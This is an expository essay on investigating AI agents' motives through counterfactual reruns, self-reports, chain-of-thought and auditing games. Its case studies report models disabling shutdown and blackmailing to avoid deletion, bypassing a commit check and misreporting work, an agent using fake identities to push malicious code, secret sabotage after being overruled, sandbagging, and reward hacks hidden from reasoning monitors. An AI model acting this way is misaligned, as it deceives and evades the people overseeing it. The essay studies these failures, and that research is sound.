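When an AI agent does something alarming, people have to work out what it was trying to do. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors the agent's actions. The agent may have been trying to escape oversight, or to speed up a slow program by removing monitoring it treated as wasted time. If it was only trying to speed up the program, a filter that holds back destructive commands until someone approves them should be enough, but an agent that wanted to escape oversight would look for a way round the filter.

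Researchers call the investigation of such cases *model forensics*. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realizing it. These definitions concern what the system knew, so a finding of misalignment doesn't establish the system's objective. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule may be trying to finish its task, protect a third party or gain power.

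An investigator with a complete record of an AI agent's run can restart the same model at the same moment hundreds of times and change one sentence. Batson couldn't do this with people, so he had to compare women who had an easy escape with other women who had a difficult one.

### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out, on closer study, to have a less alarming explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although they had instructions to allow the shutdown. They also had instructions to solve the problems, which they couldn't do once they were off, so disabling the mechanism did not necessarily show a desire for self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda told the models that the shutdown instruction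 took priority.

The result is good evidence against a strong desire for self-preservation, because a model with that desire should have gone on resisting. It is weak evidence against a mild desire, since a model that obeyed clear orders would have stopped even if it mildly wanted to keep running.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Its prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly contributed, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

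The researchers chose these ten cases to show that alarming behaviour can have an innocent cause, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Some of the causes are also not very innocent. Anthropic traced the overly aggressive actions of Claude Mythos Preview to its eagerness to complete the user's task despite the risks. Completing the task is a harmless aim, but an agent that takes such risks to achieve it can still cause harm.

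### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of what an agent intended. Suppose an agent took action a, which caused outcome o. The agent intended o if some other action a′ would be just as good for it if a′ were also certain to cause o. The idea is that an agent that acted to bring about an outcome should lose its reason to act once that outcome is guaranteed.

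In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 50 to Bob and an intact garage is worth 20. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 70, so he wouldn't burn it. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring him only 20, so he would still burn it. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would do so.

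The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may resist being switched off, because it can't fetch anything when it is off. If it were certain to stay on, it would not resist, so by this test it intended to stay on. To find out whether staying on was an ultimate aim, we could instead guarantee that the coffee will arrive. A robot that resisted only to get the coffee should then let someone switch it off.

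An agent may also have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed any one benefit whether or not she gives, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would change the decision if guaranteed, and count everything in those sets as intended. This includes all three of Alice's reasons but leaves out the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. An experimenter who guaranteed only one benefit at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Batson's critics could raise the same objection to experiments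 that removed one selfish motive at a time.

The agent also has to believe the guarantee. If Bob doesn't trust the insurer, its promise won't stop him from burning the garage. The paper proves that a purely behavioural version of its test agrees with the one based on the agent's beliefs and values, but only for an agent that reliably chooses the best action and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

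Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, apply the test for intention to language models. If a user reports a heart attack, a model may tell him to call an ambulance. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, and the model tells him to take aspirin instead, it passes the test for having intended him to call one. A model that answers at random will also change its advice sometimes, so the researchers look for a consistent pattern over many multiple-choice questions.

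Some of the study's questions offer an unethical means to a goal. In one, an ambitious user's superior holds the only suitable job, and the model can suggest spreading rumours about the superior. Under the study's test, a model intends the rumours as a means if it suggests them only when no other suitable job is available. The Claude models scored about 25%, the score expected from random answers. Two small Llama models usually chose the unethical option whether or not it was needed. By this test they showed little sign of intending it as a means, although their advice was worse than that of a model that suggests rumours only when nothing else will work.

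### Hypotheses from reasoning, tests from changes

*Model Incrimination* describes six environments in which AI agents do something concerning, and a procedure for finding out why. The investigators first read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to get hypotheses. Since this reasoning can misrepresent what drives the behaviour, they then run counterfactual tests, changing one feature of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes as it should if a proposed motive is correct. They can't check their conclusion against the true motive, so they rely on agreement between different tests.

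In one investigation with this method, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to improve a fundraising email to investors for a company based in Myanmar. Among the company's documents, it found a legal review showing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests, the company's reputation and the low chance that a human would catch the problem. The investigators then changed the documents or the recipient.

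| Version of the task | Runs in which the model disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Original email to investors | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with routine business | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |
| Email to the company's board | 88% |
| Email to a reporter | 29% |
| Email to a regulator | 23% |
| Email to landlords | 11% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single change. The legal concerns and the risk to investors each accounted for roughly 10 points, and the company's reputation accounted for almost none. The model, like Alice, seems to have had several reasons.

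The model disclosed more to people with money at stake. The investigators took this as evidence against a purely ethical motive, because a regulator or a reporter could do more about surveillance than most investors could. This is a reasonable conclusion, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose. A pitch that hides the main client misleads an investor about what she is buying, and a model that objected to helping with deception might react most strongly to that. Removing the ethical content has a similar problem, because it also removes some of what would worry a lawyer in the legal review.

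Testing factors separately could also have missed some of them. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference to disclosure in the original task, but lowered it from 18% to 13% once the investigators had removed several other factors.

### A lazy model

Another case concerned an apparent dislike of work. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit its changes (save them to the project's official record). The check found many old errors in the library and blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that the errors would take a lot of work to fix.

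The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort. If it was, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended that when asked what someone else ought to do in the same situation, and it never did. The results of these two quite different tests together make a good case for what the researchers call laziness.

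The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly. But it might have known about the disapproval and still not favoured the narrow review, because it suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or was willing to cut corners but not to conceal it.

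The absence of a cover-up is stronger evidence of innocence if a guilty model would attempt one often. Suppose an innocent model always chooses the broad review, and we see no attempt to hide in 20 runs with shortcuts. A guilty model that hides its work 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of producing this record, so the record shifts the odds towards innocence by about 8 to 1. One that hides its work only 1% of the time would have an 82% chance, so the odds would hardly change. Nobody knows which rate is closer for Kimi. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could easily be wrong.

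### Strategic and non-strategic influences

Each of these investigations concerned one model in one situation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for influences that operate across many models and situations. Its paper *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In each environment, a model could do something its operators wouldn't want, such as deleting messages that recommended restricting it. The researchers switched 12 features of the situation on and off at random.

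They called six of these features *strategic*, because they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to the model's continued operation, human monitoring, and a conflict between the model's aims and its operators'. The six *non-strategic* features included the date of the scenario and an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

Strategic features accounted for about half of the change in behaviour overall, and between 30% and 70% in most models. The institute notes that choosing different features could have changed this split. The effects of single features are more informative. Giving the model an explicit goal, or suggesting that the humans had different aims, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. This would raise the rate from 10% to about 14%, or from 40% to 50%.

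The institute concluded that earlier examples of misconduct were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations. The results count against the idea that models misbehave only by accident, because accidents shouldn't become more common when the model has more to gain. But they don't show whose goal the model was serving. A model told to promote global coordination may delete a message because it is too eager to follow that instruction. The institute also says a conflict of goals might simply draw the model's attention to the chance to delete something. Switching features at random can't rule this out, because the conflict and the attention it attracts always occur together.

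### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, November 2026) examines how a model weighs an assigned goal against a harm. It pairs each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, giving 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. All the results come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

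They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to do. Its answers put the goals on a scale of importance, G, and the harms on a scale of severity, H. They then used these scales to predict its choice in each conflict with a simple formula:

log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ α + β₁G − β₂H

The formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. So the model chose roughly as if it were trading importance off against severity.

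The rate of harm still depended heavily on how they presented the conflict. The table shows the results for 94 conflicts in four formats. The last column is the product of the middle two.

| Format | Runs that ended in harm or refusal | Harmful share of those runs | Harmful share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story, choose A or B | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Short story, describe the next action | 92% | 52% | 48% |
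| Short story, issue a command to a tool | 87% | 85% | 74% |
| Mailbox the model must search for the facts | 16% | about 18% | 3% |

In the mailbox test, 84% of runs ended with neither a refusal nor a harmful act, though an observer who saw only that test might conclude that the model nearly always refuses to do harm. An observer who saw only the tool commands would think that the model put its goal first. The researchers also supplied the goals, so even a perfect account of these choices would describe what the model does with an assigned goal and give little evidence about any goal of its own.

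### The July 2026 incident

Real incidents have been harder to investigate than these simulations. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

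In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute concluded that the agent did these things to complete the exercise, so its immediate aim is fairly clear. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it to. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it.

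It was harder to tell whether the agent believed the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the attack was a mistake by the definitions of model forensics. In August the institute said its evidence on what the agent believed was mixed.

### Replaying the attack

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, introduced a replay of the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its record into a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the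 exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.)

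If the attack had depended on a belief that the maintainer was simulated, evidence against that belief should have reduced it. The same reasoning underlies the tests for the bottled-water drinker who thinks his tap water is contaminated, and here it provides strong evidence that the attack was not an honest mistake. The prohibition worked much better than the evidence did, which suggests that the model responded more to a direct order than to who would get hurt.

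The model's answers to direct questions are less conclusive, because what it says in a conversation about the attack may differ from what it represented during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

They also found what they call *motivated reasoning*. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In the terms used for the two shopkeepers, the observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't have moved the odds. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion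 that the maintainer was simulated.

Random errors would have gone in both directions, so something was biasing the model. It may have been a goal of continuing, or an expectation that things were simulated, since much of the exercise was. The word "motivated" therefore goes slightly beyond this evidence, though that expectation can't explain why the model attacked after saying that the maintainer was real.

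Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this part of the replay often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The investigators found mentions of possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, so some models may have disregarded the harm without ever forming a view about whether it was real.

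### Three models, three explanations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this explanation on what the models wrote about their surroundings. In September it withdrew the explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

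For the new assessment, Anthropic restarted the models at different points in the original records and altered the evidence in front of them.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Stronger signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet, then real, at which point it stopped | It usually carried on attacking |
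| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely |

These models did similar things, apparently for different reasons. Opus 4.7's conduct comes closest to an honest mistake, because it misunderstood what it was allowed to do and changed course when it understood better. Anthropic still calls that conduct reckless, since the model attacked a company it knew to be real and hardly ever checked whether it had permission. Reruns suggest that the research model stopped partly by luck, although it looks conscientious in the original record. An agent can act differently each time it is run on the same task, so an investigator who has only one run can easily mistake a chance outcome for a stable tendency.

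Mythos 5 repeatedly remarked that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated, so its belief about whether they were real is a poor explanation of its plan. Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task, and found no sign of goals beyond it. It searched the training records for the source of the bias but did not find a single cause.

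The results of the two Mythos 5 replays don't entirely agree. In Anthropic's replay, unambiguous evidence that the internet was real made the model stop. In UK AISI's replay, 16 additions to the summary did not make it stop, even though some stated that the maintainer was real. The incidents were different, and a statement in a summary may influence the model less than evidence it finds itself. Neither result is enough to establish how Mythos 5 treats real people in general.

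Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's conduct in the institute's incident "a severe form of dishonesty". The phrase describes the means the model chose. Under the test of guaranteed outcomes, the model intended the deception if it would have left the maintainer alone had the code been certain to be accepted. It could meet that test without any interest in deceiving people for its own sake.

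### Safety research done badly

An agent can also cause harm by leaving work undone, as in two of the ten cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. In one, UK AISI found that models of the Claude 4.5 family were more reluctant to help with certain kinds of safety research, such as reducing self-preservation in AI systems. This looked like a sign of worrying motives, but when Anthropic investigated similar cases, it found that the model may have taken the request for an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules.

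In the other, DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test. Documents in the test described what would happen to the model's deployment if it scored too well, and the model often read them as an instruction to do badly. It was apparently trying to obey, but an observer who saw only the low scores might have concluded that it was protecting itself.

A model that did safety research badly without telling anyone would be harder to catch than one that openly refused. Suppose a company gave a model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable, and the model did worse under the safety description. Lack of skill couldn't easily explain the difference, but the motive would still be uncertain. The model might object to the work, or the description might make it more cautious or lead it to expect a different kind of grading. To test whether an objection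 was responsible, the company could keep the safety description and remove whatever was objectionable about the project. If it was, the model should then do as well as it does on the tasks described as capabilities research.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case with clearer signs of intent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to an experiment at an AI company and been overruled. In one run, it reasoned that its colleagues would restart the experiment if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly.

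This can't have been an ordinary mistake, because the model had read the decision and planned around it. Its motive is less certain, because the researchers had written the objections into the agent's message history before the run began. Gemini may have shared those objections, or it may have been continuing to play a character who held them. The researchers also looked for scenarios that would bring out such failures, so the rate of 11 in 20 doesn't estimate how often Gemini sabotages real work.

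### Suspecting a test

Lynch and colleagues also found that Gemini often wrote that it might be in a test. Such *evaluation awareness* makes an experiment on an AI agent hard to interpret, just as the commercial shopkeeper's conduct is if he may have taken the tourist for an inspector. A model that notices only that its surroundings look artificial doesn't know which behaviour the testers hope to see, but if it also guesses the purpose of the test, it can behave accordingly.

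Suppose a model with a harmful motive misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the tests it recognizes, while a harmless model never misbehaves. If the harmful model recognizes no tests, 20 passed tests favour harmlessness by about a million to one. If it recognizes each test with 90% probability, it passes each test 95% of the time, and 20 passed tests favour harmlessness by less than 3 to 1.

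Test awareness complicated the replay of the July incident. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Both explanations could be true, and a simulated replay can't easily separate them. Similarly, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't spontaneously attempt sabotage in UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

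One way to check whether suspicion of a test affects a model's behaviour is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the fundraising case, Kimi disclosed the problem about equally often in both. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, but 20 runs are too few to show a difference. This check also misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

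Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular kind of misconduct and then deliberately committed it, as if that were what the testers wanted. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing misconduct by a model that says it is in a simulation, because some models say the same thing in real use. Mythos 5, for example, said it in July while dealing with a real maintainer.

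### Whether there is one motive to find

All these inquiries try to explain an action by a motive, but a language model may not have motives in the ordinary sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network drives a behaviour while another part represents it as wrong. Mythos 5 would then have no single opinion about the maintainer to discover. The judgement it expresses in its answers and the plan it follows when it acts could both be real features of the network and have little influence on each other.

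The same essay deals with this by treating a motive, much as Dennett did, as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. By this standard, laziness is a good description of Kimi K2 Thinking if it also predicts shortcuts in other kinds of tedious work. Recklessness seems a better description of Mythos 5 than malice, because it explains both the attacks and the model's lack of interest in anything beyond the task. Saying that Qwen prefers its goal to avoiding harm predicts very little unless we also specify whether it is choosing an answer, using a tool or searching a mailbox.

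People are not perfectly consistent either. Some players in the dictator game were generous until they could avoid learning how their choice affected the other player, and no fixed concern for that player would explain both choices. Psychologists could still learn something about these players' motives by specifying the circumstances of each choice. But investigators can use a lifetime of experience with people to guess which circumstances matter, and much of that experience may not apply to a language model.

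Model forensics could be tested on cases where the answer is already known. The researchers sketch one such case, in which an agent has to repay a friend. In one version, secret instructions lead the agent to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. In the other, the agent pays the friend correctly, and the researchers then alter the friend's address throughout the record, so that the record shows the payment going to the same misspelt address. A good investigation should incriminate the first agent and clear the second.

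## Self-reports, written reasoning and internal activity

When an agent's actions don't show what it was trying to do, an investigator can ask it. People and language models can usually give an answer, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people are often wrong about why they acted as they did.

### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether the position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

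People make similar mistakes about what influences their decisions to help others. Latané and Darley found that a person who overhears what sounds like an epileptic seizure is less likely to help when more people overhear it. The participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them.

People also report influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying a common theory about what moves readers. On their view, even when people explain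 their own behaviour correctly, they do so only because the theory happens to fit.

These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that the experimental situation could have shaped the participants' answers. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the position of a pair may have made it look brighter to some people. If so, a shopper who said she chose the brightest pair was right about her reason, even though that pair was no brighter than the others.

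The stockings study also provides little evidence about objectives. The shoppers knew they were trying to pick the best pair, but they were mistaken about what had produced their judgement. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this difference by accepting, in a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

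A shopkeeper can tell us that he plans to give correct change. It is harder for him to tell us whether he would still do so if he could cheat safely, because he would have to know what his plan depends on. Hutcheson's farmer makes this harder kind of claim when he says that he loves his children without any thought of benefit to himself.

### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Later work has found that people can be quite accurate about what influenced them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to report something close to a reward function. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated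 from the choices.

The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in a second. It was 0.57 when participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

Participants might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an outsider could from seeing those choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person, who was paid to infer the weights accurately. These observers were in effect doing inverse reinforcement learning. Their average correlation was lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants seem to have known something that the observers couldn't get from the choices. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* cautions that inference is difficult to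 rule out completely as the source of an accurate report. Someone may have a good theory about herself without having observed her own thinking.

The experimenters had told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, which few people do when they shop. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures, including people's ratings of their own insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An observer who can't check a report against choices therefore has little basis for deciding whom to believe. The weights also don't show why a person wants a feature, since someone who cares most about size may want room for children or for parties.

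### What models say about themselves

A language model's explanation of an act can depend on whether the act is presented as its own. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated a case involving a secret number. One model defended its act far more often when the record was presented in the first person than when the same record was presented in the third person. We can't entirely exclude that the model defended itself because it knew it had meant well, as a person might, but a simple tendency to take its own side would produce the same result. An investigator who asked only "Why did you do that?" would get the more favourable account.

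People will even defend choices they never made. *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions* describes work by Johansson and colleagues, who used sleight of hand to trick people into explaining decisions that weren't theirs. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepSeek R1, tracing one case of deception to the model's aim of staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up. None of the other models they studied did this.

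Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's description of itself changes when its behaviour does. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

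At each stage, the researchers scored the model's harmfulness, intentions and self-assessment on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmfulness, they gave it 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of ten answers to each. For intentions, they asked it to choose between harmful and harmless actions. For self-assessment, they asked whether it was, for example, good or evil. Sometimes they asked this indirectly, by having the model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. The original models scored close to zero on all three measures.

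| Training | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation was 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment, 0.89 between intentions and self-assessment, and 0.90 between harmfulness and intentions. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in exactly the same order.) So these models' reports contained information about how they behaved.

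The self-reports were least reliable after an attempted repair, which is when a developer would most want to use them. Correct trivia answers reduced the models' harmfulness by about two fifths but their self-assessed harmfulness by more than three quarters, so the self-assessments made the repair look much more effective than it was. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, because the largest model's behaviour returned almost to normal, with a harmfulness of 0.18.

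Vaugrante and colleagues take the results as evidence that a model's introspective judgements can track real changes in its alignment. A simpler explanation may be that training changed how the models talk about everything, including themselves. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil because that is the wrong answer for a helpful assistant. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, and they hadn't learned to give wrong trivia answers.

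### Written reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the text can help cause the action. That makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. It is especially useful for learning how the model understood its situation. In the fundraising case, the investigators got the idea from Kimi K2.5's reasoning that the model might be disclosing the surveillance because no human was likely to catch the problem.

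Kimi's written reasoning doesn't show which considerations affected its decision. Ethics wasn't the reason it cited most often for disclosure, but removing the ethical content had the largest effect on what it did. Even in some runs where it kept quiet, Kimi wrote that the surveillance was a serious problem, but concluded that the company's leaders should decide whether to disclose it. Because similar concerns appeared in both kinds of run, Singh and colleagues needed counterfactual tests to tell which ones influenced Kimi's choice.

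Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacks* reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), show that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

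If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

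The change makes reasoning that doesn't mention hacking much weaker evidence of good conduct. If honest solutions never mention hacking, such reasoning lowered the odds of a hack by a factor of about 9 (1/0.112) at the start of training, but by a factor of less than 3 at the end. Training favoured any reasoning that escaped the penalty, including reasoning that left out the shortcut, so the omission doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything.

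Some models can also control their reasoning when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet. This ability makes it easier for a model to conceal a motive, but having the ability doesn't show that a model uses it that way.

### Audits with a known answer

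In an *auditing game*, researchers plant an objective or a behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. In a separate game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could use only inputs and outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

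Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted the behaviours by training some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder method gave them examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also penalized confessions. After this, the models rarely confessed but still behaved in the same way, so training can evidently remove a self-report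 without changing the behaviour it describes.

The auditor could always talk to the model, and in most conditions the auditor had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
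| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model generated a wide range of prompts for the three best tools. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than conversation alone.

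A model's training affected the auditor's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

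Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents. These models had learned the behaviour from raw text about it, so the tool probably got them to reproduce some of that text. When a model that favoured Anthropic researchers was asked to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the favouritism. In both cases the tool recovered part of the model's training material, which revealed the answer because researchers had written it to teach the behaviour. The agent that ran past the coin had no such material in its training, since nobody had meant to teach it to go right.

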